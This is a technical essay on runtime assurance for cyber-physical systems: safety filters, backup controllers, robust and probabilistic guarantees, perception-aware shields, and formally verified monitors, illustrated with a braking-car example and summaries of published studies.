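A place that is safe now may not stay safe, as when a drone hovering in an empty sky runs out of battery and falls. Engineers can account for this by making the resource part of the state. Once the drone's state includes battery charge, hovering is not invariant, because the charge keeps falling, but standing on the ground with the motors off is. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel as the fifth state variable in their spacecraft model. It falls whenever the thrusters fire, and one safety rule is that it must never drop below zero.

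Moving surroundings cause a similar problem. If the wall rolls towards the car at 0.5 m/s, standing still is no longer safe, and the backup plan has to end with the car reversing at least that fast on a clear road. The proof for gatekeeper covers this case by letting the constraint set and the terminal set change with time. At every moment, the terminal set must lie within the constraint set, and the backup controller must be able to keep the machine in the terminal set as that set moves.

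*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) explains that a monitor has to compare each point on the backup path with the obstacles' predicted positions at that time. The monitor also needs a terminal condition for after the prediction ends. That condition is the harder part because nobody can predict traffic forever. In Kim and colleagues' hallway simulation, the side pocket could serve as a terminal set because the moving obstacle never entered it.

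If a machine maps its surroundings as it goes, the proof needs one more assumption, which for Cherenson and colleagues is that the region known to be safe never shrinks. This is reasonable for a drone over open country but not for a robot in an office, where somebody may close a door after the monitor has accepted a plan that leads through it. The stored plan would then end in a collision.

### Planning for every permitted disturbance

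Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to deal with a model that doesn't match reality. One is to add detail to the model, but this can take a lot of work, and the detailed model sometimes predicts worse than the simple one. The other is to add a disturbance to the model and assume only that the disturbance stays within certain bounds.

The monitor then has to compute a reachable set for each step, as in the robot study. All these sets must lie within the constraint set, and the last must also lie within the terminal set. The terminal set must be *robustly invariant*, which means no permitted disturbance can push the machine out of it while the backup controller is active.

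The induction then works as before. Whatever disturbance occurs in the next cycle, the machine ends up in one of the states the monitor predicted. The monitor has already checked everything that can happen from there, so the rest of the plan is still safe.

Suppose wind and slopes can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. Full braking then slows the car by between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s². After two seconds of braking from 4 m/s, it has travelled between 5.6 and 6.4 m and is moving at between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s. In the worst case, it stops after travelling 10 m in total.

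The plan also has to end by holding the car with its brakes instead of commanding zero acceleration. Under a zero-acceleration command, a steady push of 0.2 m/s² would roll a car that had stopped half a metre from the wall into it after 2.2 seconds. The brakes are strong enough to resist that push.

### What robustness costs

Planning for the worst case makes the layer intervene earlier. If the disturbance can be as large as w, a car at speed v needs v²/(2(1 − w)) metres to stop. At 4 m/s this is 8 m without disturbances, 10 m for w = 0.2, 16 m for w = 0.5 and 40 m for w = 0.8. On a calm, level road, a layer designed for w = 0.2 intervenes half a second earlier than necessary and stops the car 2 m short of the wall.

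Exact reachable sets are usually too slow to compute, so monitors use simpler shapes that contain them. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) uses boxes. It computes them by simulating one system with twice as many variables, which tracks the lower and upper limit of each original variable. For the car after two seconds, the box would include a state in which the car has travelled 6.4 m and is moving at 1.6 m/s. That state is impossible, because only the weakest braking takes the car that far, and it leaves the car moving at 2.4 m/s. Including it does no harm in this example, but in other cases a monitor may reject a safe plan because of states that could never occur.

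Abate and Coogan tested their filter on a simulated platoon of three vehicles, ignoring collisions. Neighbouring vehicles had to stay within 8 units of each other, and the backup controller pulled them together like springs. The filter let the platoon leave the region verified in advance only if the backup could bring it back within a second. The platoon kept within its limits, but each optimisation took an average of 0.54 s, and the simulation needed one for every hundredth of a second. The program would have to run more than fifty times faster to control real vehicles at that rate.

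Measurements taken while the machine runs can reduce uncertainty about the machine itself. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) treats unknown quantities such as mass or damping as fixed numbers within known ranges, and uses measurements to narrow the ranges. If a car's brakes are known only to deliver between 0.5 and 1 m/s², the layer has to allow 16 m for stopping from 4 m/s. Narrowing the range to between 0.9 and 1 m/s² reduces that distance to 8.9 m. However, the measurements have to be informative, and driving without braking provides no information about the brakes. The terminal set must still be invariant for every value in the original range.

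Daş and colleagues also give a general formula for how far the real backup path can stray from the predicted one. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the manoeuvre, because in some systems an existing error causes further error. This doesn't happen in the car, so the formula overestimates how far it can stray. If the car's braking is uncertain by 0.2 m/s², the formula gives a bound of 10.7 after four seconds, with position and speed combined into one number, but the real error cannot exceed 1.8. They present the formula as one possible bound, and a designer who knows more about the system can use a tighter one.

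Another way to reduce this drawback is to accept a small probability of failure. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter surrounds each plan with a tube that widens over time and contains the true path with a chosen probability. The plan must stay farther from the limits as the tube widens. The probability applies to the whole run, which is a much stronger guarantee than the same probability for each cycle. At ten cycles a second, a layer makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it is right in 99.99% of cycles and its errors are independent, it has less than a 3% chance of getting through an hour without an error. Wabersich and Zeilinger can give a single probability for the whole run because their uncertainty is about fixed properties of the machine, which, unlike random gusts, do not change from one cycle to the next.

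### Which assumptions researchers state

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines the assumptions behind published guarantees for cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. It excludes papers without explicit guarantees and papers very similar to others in the collection.

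They searched the text for assumptions, including ones introduced by phrases such as "provided that", and found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They ignored assumptions that nothing could prove false, such as that the environment "behaves reasonably". They sorted the rest using 14 labels in four categories. An assumption could have several labels, so the shares below are out of 637 labels.

| Category | What it covers | Share |
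|---|---|---|
| Modelling | how the model simplifies the system, where it is valid, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | surroundings, human behaviour, faults, outside tools and data | 19.0% |
| Physical | physical laws, actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensors and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels. Even papers that guaranteed safety rarely stated assumptions about sensors and perception, although a monitor that overestimates the distance to a wall can approve a plan that hits it. Li and colleagues suspect that many papers assume accurate sensing without saying so.

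They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states, which they see as a gap. Runtime assurance cannot fully avoid this limit, since no controller can save a car that is 7 m from the wall at 4 m/s. Their advice to report the size and shape of the starting set still makes sense, because a guarantee that covers very few starting states has little practical value.

The counts show which assumptions researchers write down, not which matter most or fail most often. Only a quarter of the papers in the collection are about runtime assurance, so the shares may differ for those papers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by hand is subjective, and that they may have put some assumptions about sensors under the broad label for simplifications. They add that page limits could explain some omissions, and that engineers may deal with these matters in deployed systems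 without publishing how.

### A guarantee about the model

All these proofs are about a model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from its model. An induction is especially fragile because if the machine has no safe plan in one cycle, the proof no longer covers any later cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even minor deviations can make a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that steers the machine back to states where the original filter works. This problem always has a solution because it may violate the constraints at a penalty.

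Mehmood and colleagues reply that traditional control theory needs an accurate model too. That is true, but it shows only that runtime assurance is no worse off than the alternatives. Li and colleagues offer a better answer. They write the connection between the proof and the world as

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ the real system has the property.

The mathematical proof establishes the first condition. The second is a list of factual claims, which engineers can test if they are precise enough. For example, "full braking slows the car by at least 0.8 m/s² on every road it will use" is easier to test than "the brakes work well." Engineers can measure braking on wet and sloping roads before deployment, and the layer can compare its predictions with the car's actual motion. If a tenth of a second of full braking reduces the speed by less than 0.08 m/s, after allowing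 for measurement error, the claim is false.

Tests of this kind can refute an assumption but never fully confirm it, because the next road may be more slippery than any tested. They may also reveal a false assumption too late. If the layer first detects weak brakes when the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the car can no longer stop in time, so the layer would have to test the brakes while there is still room to stop.

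For assumptions that rest on data, Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities:

Pr[ Pr[the guarantee holds during a run] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability covers what happens in operation, and the outer probability covers the data that engineers happened to collect. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of repetitions of the data collection would produce a system that meets its guarantee in at least 99.9% of runs. Both figures hold only if future conditions resemble those during data collection.

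Designers can also make an assumption more likely to be true by weakening it. The brakes are more likely to deliver at least 0.5 m/s² than at least 0.8, but assuming the lower figure means that at 4 m/s the layer has to intervene 16 m from the wall instead of 10. Looser bounds don't help with effects that the model leaves out. If the model contains only the wall, a layer that allows for very weak brakes still has no protection against a second car approaching from the side.

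## How the guarantee weakens when an assumption fails

When an assumption is false, the resulting harm can be small or unlimited. If a car's brakes are slightly weaker than assumed, engineers can calculate in advance how far it will overrun and allow for that distance. They can't calculate a similar margin for a second car that the model leaves out.

### Small faults at the last safe moment

Suppose the layer waits as long as it can, so the backup controller starts braking when the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. With perfect brakes, v² falls by 2 for every metre travelled, and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

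If the brakes deliver only 90% of their strength, v² falls by 1.8 per metre. The car needs 16/1.8 = 8.89 m to stop but has only 8 m. At the wall v² is still 1.6, so the car hits it at 1.26 m/s. If the brakes work at full strength but come on a tenth of a second late, the car covers 0.4 m at full speed, brakes for the remaining 7.6 m, and hits the wall at 0.89 m/s.

Engineers can turn each overrun into a buffer by having the layer switch that much earlier.

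| Fault | Impact speed without a buffer | Buffer needed at 4 m/s | Buffer needed at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 90% | 1.26 m/s | 0.89 m | 3.56 m |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 0.89 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.80 m |
| Both | 1.52 m/s | 1.29 m | 4.36 m |

The buffer for the delay grows in proportion to the speed, while the buffer for the brakes grows with the square of the speed. A fixed buffer of 1.29 m would therefore be enough at 4 m/s but far too short at 8 m/s. A layer that allows for both faults should test whether 0.1v + v²/1.8 ≤ d.

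Even small faults cause a noticeable impact. If the brakes are 1% too weak, the car hits the wall at 0.4 m/s, with a tenth of its original speed but only 1% of its original energy.

Delays can also leave the layer with outdated observations. In a doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) designed shields that withstand delayed observations and tested them in a driving simulator. When the latest observation is old, an action is certain to be safe only if it is safe in every state the car could have reached since.

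### Input-to-state safety

The buffers in the table apply only to two faults in one manoeuvre. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) derived a general bound for filters that use the barrier condition. At the time, engineers usually added a buffer without any way to estimate how large it had to be.

The filter enforces ḣ + αh ≥ 0 in its model. Let δ be the most that a disturbance can add to the rate at which h falls. The real machine then satisfies only

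ḣ ≥ −αh − δ.

Now define g = h + δ/α. Because δ/α is constant, g changes at the same rate as h, and substituting g into the inequality gives ġ ≥ −αg. So g never falls faster than an exponential decay, and if it starts positive it stays positive. If h is non-negative at the start, it follows that at all later times

h ≥ −δ/α.

This property is *input-to-state safety*. The machine may leave the original safe set, but it stays within a slightly larger one, which shrinks toward the original as the disturbance gets smaller. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 paper, applies the idea to humanoid robots.

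For example, suppose a filter directly sets the speed of a slow trolley that has to stop at a painted line. If h is the distance d to the line, the barrier condition limits the speed to αd. If the wheels turn up to 0.1 m/s faster than commanded, then δ = 0.1. With α = 1, the trolley can cross the line by at most 0.1 m, because at that point the filter commands a reverse speed of 0.1 m/s, which cancels the error. With α = 4, it can cross by at most 0.025 m. An engineer who wants the trolley never to cross can move the line in the software back by this maximum overshoot.

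### When the bound is a distance

For the trolley, h is a distance, so −δ/α is also a distance. For other choices of h, the bound has to be converted into a distance. A robot that must stay outside a round obstacle might use h = s² − r², where s is its distance from the centre and r is the obstacle's radius. Suppose the bound is h ≥ −0.1. If r = 1 m, the robot stays at least about 0.95 m from the centre, so it intrudes by at most about 5 cm. If r = 0.2 m, the same bound doesn't exclude any position, because the lowest value of h is −0.04, at the centre. Kolathaya and Ames therefore restrict their theorem to disturbances small enough that −δ/α stays above the lowest value h can take.

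In *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) define input-to-state safety directly by how far the state can get from the safe set. They show this is equivalent to the definition that uses h, provided h rises and falls steadily with that distance. But the distance is measured between states, so for the car it combines metres and metres per second. An engineer who wants to know how far the car will overrun still has to work out the position separately.

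### Why the bound needs spare braking power

The formula alone is not enough to choose α, though it seems to favor the largest possible value. The inequality behind it must also hold outside the safe set, where h is negative and the filter requires h to rise again. The trolley can meet this requirement by reversing, but the car cannot, because it is already braking fully at the edge of its safe set.

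If we apply the formula anyway, it gives the wrong answer. At 4 m/s with brakes at 90%, h = 2d − v² falls by up to 0.8 per second, so δ = 0.8. With α = 1, the formula gives h ≥ −0.8. Since h equals 2d once the car has stopped, the car should overrun by at most 0.4 m. If the wall were not there, it would actually overrun by 0.89 m.

As in the previous section, the solution is to plan for weaker brakes than the car has. The layer that assumes 0.8 m/s² of braking takes over at 10 m, so a car with brakes at 90% of full strength stops with 1.11 m to spare.

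Lyu and colleagues studied faults that scale the controller's output, such as weak brakes. They describe filters that keep the machine safe even if the actuators deliver only half of what the controller commands, provided there are no other disturbances. To do this, the filters make stronger corrections. The analysis puts no upper limit on the command, so it does not cover a car that is already braking as hard as it can.

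Without spare control, a disturbance can also push a system arbitrarily far past its safety limit. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of a quantity x that must not exceed 2. With no control or disturbance, x shrinks at a rate equal to x, so it stays within the limit. A disturbance w adds x²w to the rate of change. If w is constant at 0.4, x still cannot pass 2. If w is 1 and x starts at 2, x grows to infinity in 0.7 seconds. They add a control term of −x², which gets stronger as x grows, and prove that x then never exceeds 2.25 for w up to 1.

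### Treating model error as a disturbance

Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, used a small quadcopter flying near an obstacle to test a filter that allows for disturbances. They modelled the drone very simply and treated the model's errors as an unknown acceleration within fixed limits. In each cycle, the filter simulated 64 ways that acceleration could vary over the next five seconds and guarded against the worst one. It kept the drone clear of the obstacle on all six test routes, whereas the drone always collided when the filter made no allowance for model errors.

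The filter that assumed an accurate model was also safe when α was small enough, because it then started correcting the drone at a greater distance from the obstacle. But Knoedler and colleagues point out that a suitable value is hard to know in advance. Their filter was safe at every value of α they tested.

Allowing for disturbances helped less on a simulated off-road racing car disturbed by random noise. Without a filter, 80% of runs ended in a crash, compared with 12% with the filter that treated the model as exact and 9% with the one that allowed for disturbances. The benefit may have been smaller because random pushes partly cancel, while a persistent model error pushes a vehicle the same way for seconds. Preparing for 64 sampled disturbances also doesn't guarantee safety against a worse one outside the sample.

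### Random failures add up over time

Some failures have no useful upper limit, only a probability. Suppose that in each cycle there is an independent chance p of an error that the backup controller cannot repair. The chance of getting through N cycles safely is then

(1 − p)ᴺ,

which tends to zero as N grows, however small p is. At ten cycles a second, the risks are as follows.

| Chance of failure per cycle | Chance of failure in an hour | Average time to failure |
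|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 17 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.5% | 28 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.004% | 3 years |
| 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻⁹ | about 100,000 years |

The last row meets the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. Confirming that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take roughly three billion hours without a failure.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, which real errors often aren't. However the errors depend on each other, the chance of at least one failure in N cycles is at most Np. For p = 10⁻⁶ that is 3.6% an hour, so independence is close to the worst case. At the other extreme, a single fact, such as whether a mechanic fitted the brakes correctly, determines the outcome of every cycle, and the chance of failure is 10⁻⁶ however long the car drives.

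Most real errors lie in between. If low sun blinds a camera for a minute at a time, 600 cycles fail together. If the average is still one bad cycle in a million, the probability of a failure in a given hour is only about 0.006%. But a second monitor adds no protection if it relies on the same camera. Two monitors that each fail once in a million cycles would fail together once in a trillion if their failures were independent, but they fail together every time if the blinded camera feeds both.

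This arithmetic does not apply to deliberately falsified measurements. Al-Eryani explains that engineers can calculate the risk over a finite period from the rate of random errors, but an attacker's errors have no such rate.

### A bound for continual random disturbances

Each gust of wind uses up some of a vehicle's margin, so its chance of failing in one cycle depends on what happened in earlier ones. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) bound this risk with a result about gambling. Someone who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without going into debt, has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching £10. Mathematicians call such a fortune a *supermartingale*. Cosner and colleagues construct a quantity that behaves like this fortune and grows large only if the vehicle leaves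 its safe set.

Suppose h can never exceed M, and the filter ensures that the expected value of h after each cycle is at least r times its present value, where r is slightly below 1. If h starts at h₀, the chance of leaving the safe set within K cycles is at most

1 − (h₀/M)rᴷ.

At ten cycles a second, with r = 0.9999 and h₀ = M, the bound is 9.5% after 100 seconds and 97% after an hour. A filter with α = 1 corresponds to r ≈ 0.9, for which the bound exceeds 60% after one second. The true risk can be much lower, but to get a useful guarantee from this formula, a designer has to make the filter far more cautious. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) instead uses Freedman's inequality, which also accounts for the size and variance of the random jumps.

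A filter can overestimate its margin if it evaluates h at the expected next state instead of computing the expected value of h. For example, if h = 1 − x² and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 affects x, the expected value of h is 0.09 lower than the value of h at the expected x.

If the noise has no upper limit, as with the normal distribution, no controller can keep the machine in a bounded set forever. Cosner and colleagues explain that a large enough disturbance eventually pushes it out in one step. Real winds have a limit, but it may be too high to be useful.

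### Shields that allow a chosen amount of risk

When absolute safety is impossible, a designer can require a shield to keep the total probability of an accident below a limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do this without blocking some controllers that would have stayed below the limit anyway.

The proof uses a vehicle that goes left or right with equal probability. On either branch, its controller can choose a safe action or a fatal one, and the limit on the risk is 50%. A controller that would choose the fatal action on only one branch stays within the limit, but one that would choose it on both does not. When the controller proposes the fatal action on the left, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on the right. If the shield allows the fatal action on both branches,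 the risk can reach 100%. If it blocks the action on either branch, it interferes with a controller that stays within the limit.

Older probabilistic shields judge each action separately and block it if it raises the risk by more than a set factor or amount, so small permitted increases can add up to more than the limit. Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from a log of past situations and proposed actions. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. For each entry in the log, their program calculates the highest risk any controller could cause if the shield also allowed the proposed action, and adds the action only if this risk is within the limit.

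The shields were tested in simulation on a delivery drone and on a device that uses a limited battery to serve requests. The table gives the risk of an accident with each shield and the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

| Task and controller | Risk limit | Only the safest actions | Older probabilistic shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, reckless | 1% | 0% risk, 77% allowed | 48% risk, 100% allowed | 1% risk, 79% allowed |
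| Drone, reckless | 20% | 0% risk, 21% allowed | 24% risk, 100% allowed | 20% risk, 66% allowed |
| Drone, cautious | 20% | 0% risk, 55% allowed | 1% risk, 100% allowed | 1% risk, 86% allowed |

The older shield blocked nothing in the first two rows, so it failed to keep the controller within the limit. In the third row, the controller was safe enough without a shield, so the shield built from a log interfered unnecessarily.

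Such a shield can learn during operation, but it may add permissions only between runs. If it added them during a run, it could allow the fatal action on whichever branch the vehicle took, and the total risk would again be 100%. The method also requires a complete model with the correct probabilities. The limit applies to a single run, so a 1% risk per run becomes 63% over a hundred independent runs.

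### When perception is sometimes wrong

*Conformal prediction* replaces a neural network's single best guess with a set of possible answers. Engineers take labelled examples that the network did not see in training and record how poorly it scored the correct answer in each. They choose a cut-off that includes the correct answer in, say, 95% of the examples. For a new image, the program returns every answer that passes the cut-off. If the image comes from the same source as the examples, the set contains the correct answer with at least 95% probability.

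*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combined conformal prediction with a shield for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The researchers used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. A network classified each image as one of 15 combinations of position and heading, and the shield allowed an action only if it was acceptable for every combination in the predicted set. The researchers collected 5,500 images, used 15% of them to set the cut-off for the predicted sets, and calculated the risks over runs of up to 30 steps.

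Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also made the predicted sets larger. The shield then more often found no action that was acceptable for every member of the set, and the aircraft got stuck. At 95%, the aircraft completed its run more often than with a shield that relied on the network's best guess, but at the higher settings it usually did worse because it got stuck so often. Scarbro and colleagues leave open what should happen when the aircraft gets stuck, and suggest taking another picture, stopping or alerting a person.

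The proven safety bound assumes perfect perception. If the shield allows actions with a risk of up to λ, the chance of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided that the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck. Even with the strictest setting tested, λ = 0.1, the bound is 96% over 30 steps.

When perception is imperfect, the intended guarantee that each allowed action is probably safe could not be proved. The cut-off is valid only for images like those used to set it, but the shield changes how the aircraft moves, so the aircraft visits different positions from those in the examples. The 95% figure is also an average over all images, so the network could miss much more often in a few difficult positions. Even where the figure holds, there is a 79% chance of at least one miss in 30 independent images, though a single miss need not cause an accident.

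### Checking many candidates

Learned planners often propose several actions and try again after a rejection. Suppose a statistical check wrongly passes an unsafe action with probability p. If the planner submits n unsafe candidates, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The formula is the same as for failures over time, with candidates in place of cycles. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each check has an independent 5% chance of error (p), the chance of at least one error is 40% for ten candidates and 92% for fifty. Repeated attempts are enough to create this risk, even if the planner is not malicious. If the errors are dependent, the chance for n candidates can be as low as p, when one shared error decides every check, or as high as np, capped at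 100%.

Wan and colleagues remedy this by calculating the whole set of safe actions before looking at any proposal. Suppose the car measures a distance of 9.5 m and a speed of 4 m/s, but the true distance may be up to 0.3 m less and the true speed up to 0.1 m/s more. The layer uses the worst case, 9.2 m and 4.1 m/s, and finds that any acceleration up to about 0.9 m/s² is safe for the next tenth of a second. If the measurement errors are within their limits, every action in this set is safe, and the planner can try any number of candidates without adding to the risk.

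They prove that bounding the chance that the set contains an unsafe action is exactly what is needed to bound the chance of carrying one out, whatever program proposes the actions. If the layer calculates the set without random sampling, the risk for a whole run is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range and η is the risk left over from the design, such as a flaw in the backup controller. Neither depends on the planner, so engineers can retrain or replace it without a new safety argument.

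Γ has to cover all variables and all cycles together. If each of thirteen independent variables is within its range 95% of the time, all thirteen are within range at once only 51% of the time.

### Two situations that look the same

More calculation does not help if the sensors cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Suppose the car is 16 m from the wall at 4 m/s. On a dry road, it can safely hold its speed for another tenth of a second. On an icy road that halves its braking, it has to brake now. If both roads produce the same sensor readings, a layer that lets the car continue on 99% of dry roads will also let it continue on 99% of icy ones.

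Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let D be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any possible set of readings, so that D is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the sensors always tell them apart. Then

(chance of allowing the action when it is unsafe) + (chance of blocking it when it is safe) + D ≥ 1.

With D = 0.6, a layer that wrongly blocks the car on 5% of dry roads must wrongly let it continue on at least 35% of icy ones.

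If the layer can't tell the roads apart, the operator can still rule out ice by keeping the car off the road in freezing weather. The layer can also allow only actions that are safe on both roads, and hand over to the backup controller if there are none. A short brake test could raise D. Repeating a measurement helps only if the measurement differs between the two roads. In the standard model with normally distributed noise, a hundred readings raise Wan and colleagues' upper limit on D at most tenfold.

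### Noticing that an assumption has failed

Comparing predicted and actual motion can reveal weak brakes, but it takes longer when the measurements are noisier. Suppose the car's speed sensor has a typical error of 0.05 m/s. Two seconds of full braking should reduce the speed by 2 m/s, but brakes at 90% strength reduce it by only 1.8 m/s. The measured reduction is the difference between two readings, so its typical error is about 0.07 m/s. If the layer raises an alarm when the measured reduction is below 1.9 m/s, it will miss the weak brakes about 8% of the time and raise a false alarm about as often. Averaging four such tests lowers both rates to about 0.2%.

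The layer has to collect this evidence from earlier stops, because good agreement during ordinary driving isn't enough. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that small tracking errors do not prove that the model is valid, and recommends also checking how old the sensor data are, how uncertain the state estimate is and whether the machine can carry out the planned commands. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds a check that the backup plan is still feasible.

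Some proofs state explicitly which assumptions engineers can check before deployment and which the machine must check as it runs. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a filter for machines whose perception may be under attack, relies on one assumption of each kind.

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends specifying, for each assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response, its deadline and who is responsible. For the car, the assumption might be that the brakes deliver at least 0.8 m/s². If tests show only 0.6 m/s², the response is to switch to the lower figure, which raises the calculated stopping distance at 4 m/s from 10 m to 13.3 m. The deadline is when the car comes within 13.3 m of an obstacle.

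According to the same paper, frequent interventions by the safety filter are a warning sign, because they can mean that margins are shrinking even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The paper also notes that these checks can fail, for example because information is outdated or because there are so many alerts that people stop responding.

### What to do outside the safe set

A machine outside its calculated safe set may still be able to avoid an accident. If the set is calculated for braking at 0.8 m/s², a car travelling at 4 m/s and 9 m from a wall is outside it, because the car might need 10 m to stop. If the brakes actually deliver 0.9 m/s², the car stops in 8.89 m. The layer should therefore continue the backup manoeuvre even though it can no longer guarantee the result.

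If the actuators are strong enough, the barrier condition automatically brings the machine back toward the safe set. When h is negative, the condition requires h to rise at a rate of at least α|h|, so the violation at least halves every 0.7/α seconds. With α = 1, a trolley pushed 0.2 m over its line is at most 0.1 m over after 0.7 seconds. If the condition has no solution, Wabersich and Zeilinger's recovery method, described earlier, minimizes the violation instead.

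Sometimes an accident is unavoidable, and the aim is then to reduce the harm. For the car 7 m from the wall at 4 m/s, full braking still removes 87.5% of its kinetic energy before impact. If the assurance layer lets the primary controller's command through when no safe action exists, the car could hit the wall without any of that reduction.

The layer also shouldn't return control just because the car is back inside the old safe set. If weak brakes caused the problem, that set is wrong, and the layer must first recalculate it for the car's actual brakes.

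### Worst-case or probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee, such as Abate and Coogan's, has no time limit and requires no probabilities, but it holds only while every disturbance stays within its bound. A probabilistic guarantee allows for rare large disturbances, but it weakens over time and depends on knowing how likely those disturbances are. Knoedler and colleagues similarly write that worst-case methods may be too cautious, while risk-based methods typically need the disturbance's distribution.

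Someone has to choose the worst case, and that choice involves a probability. Suppose gusts change the car's acceleration by a random amount in each cycle, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². A gust exceeds a bound of 0.2 m/s² in the dangerous direction only about once in 32,000 cycles, but there are 36,000 cycles in an hour, so the chance of at least one such gust in an hour is 68%. Raising the bound to 0.3 m/s² reduces that chance to about 0.004% and lengthens the stopping distance at 4 m/s only from 10 m to 11.4 m.

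The 0.004% figure depends on the assumption about gusts. Real gusts come in clusters, and large ones may be far more common than a normal distribution predicts. Estimating how often something happens once in a billion cycles requires more data than most engineers will have. A worst-case bound is therefore more convincing when physics or a specification sets the limit, as with a computer's longest delay. Perception errors have no such limit, so a probabilistic guarantee is often the only kind available.

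Exceeding a bound also does not necessarily cause an accident. If a gust exceeds the 0.2 m/s² bound by 0.1 m/s² for a tenth of a second while the car brakes from 4 m/s, the stopping distance grows by about 5 cm, so a half-metre buffer would absorb ten such gusts.

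## Building the monitor: code, timing and sensors

The guarantees described so far hold only if the monitor evaluates the right formula on correct measurements in every cycle. If a programmer types v ≤ 2d instead of v² ≤ 2d, for example, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to the program. The monitor then lets a car at 4 m/s come within 2 m of the wall, and even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

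### What a theorem prover can establish

In *LEANSAFEHRC*, Rashid (2026) wrote a monitor for robots that work next to people, using Lean 4, a theorem prover (software that checks every step of a formal proof). Lean is also a programming language, so the theorems are about the program that runs, and nobody has to show separately that the code matches a model.

The user sets a warning distance, a shorter stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum contact force. The monitor then works in four steps.

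1. It rates the distance between the robot and the person as safe, warning or danger.
2. It raises the rating if another reading calls for it. Excessive speed means at least "warning", excessive force means at least "danger", and an emergency signal always means "emergency". No reading can lower the rating.
3. It looks up which actions the rating permits.
4. It chooses the mildest of them.

| Rating | Permitted actions | Chosen action |
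|---|---|---|
| Safe | all four | continue |
| Warning | reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | reduce speed |
| Danger | protective stop, emergency stop | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency stop | emergency stop |

Rashid's three main theorems hold for all possible limits and readings:

- *Policy soundness*: the table permits the chosen action at the computed rating.
- *Safe continuation*: the robot continues unchanged only if the computed rating is "safe".
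- *Minimal intervention*: no permitted action is milder than the chosen one. If severity runs from 0 (continue) to 3 (emergency stop), then severity(chosen action) ≤ severity(a) for every permitted action a.

These theorems cover the table but not the robot's motion. If a user sets the stopping distance to 1 cm, all three remain true, but the robot can't stop before it hits someone. The monitor also evaluates each set of readings separately, without predicting what comes next. Below the speed limit, it gives a person 1 m away the same rating whether the robot is approaching or retreating. Rashid leaves the choice of limits to the user and has not yet connected the monitor to live sensors or a physical robot. The case study fed the monitor seven sets of readings, including one with a safe distance but excessive force that led to a protective stop.

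Slagel and colleagues, at NASA, did include motion. They used another theorem prover, PVS, and treated the primary controller as a black box with a limited speed. The monitor tests a condition M at least every τ seconds. Their general rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three claims, linked by a handover condition G:

1. At the start, the system is safe, and M or G holds.
2. A safe system stays safe while the primary controller runs between checks, and G holds whenever M fails.
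3. From any state where G holds, the backup controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

In one example, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that they had to limit τ to the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

The same example shows why engineers should take a switching condition from the verified file rather than from a paper about it. If the follower can be up to 4 m/s faster than the leader, brakes at 1 m/s² and checks every 0.1 s, it can close 0.4 m before the next check and another 8 m while braking. It therefore needs 8.4 m on top of the minimum distance, but the formula printed in the paper gives slightly less than 8 m.

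Rashid's proof covers the running code but not motion. The NASA proof includes motion, but it covers only a model of the monitor. A complete argument would need to cover both the running code and motion, and give reasons to trust the compiler and the processor.

### Running the backup controller in time

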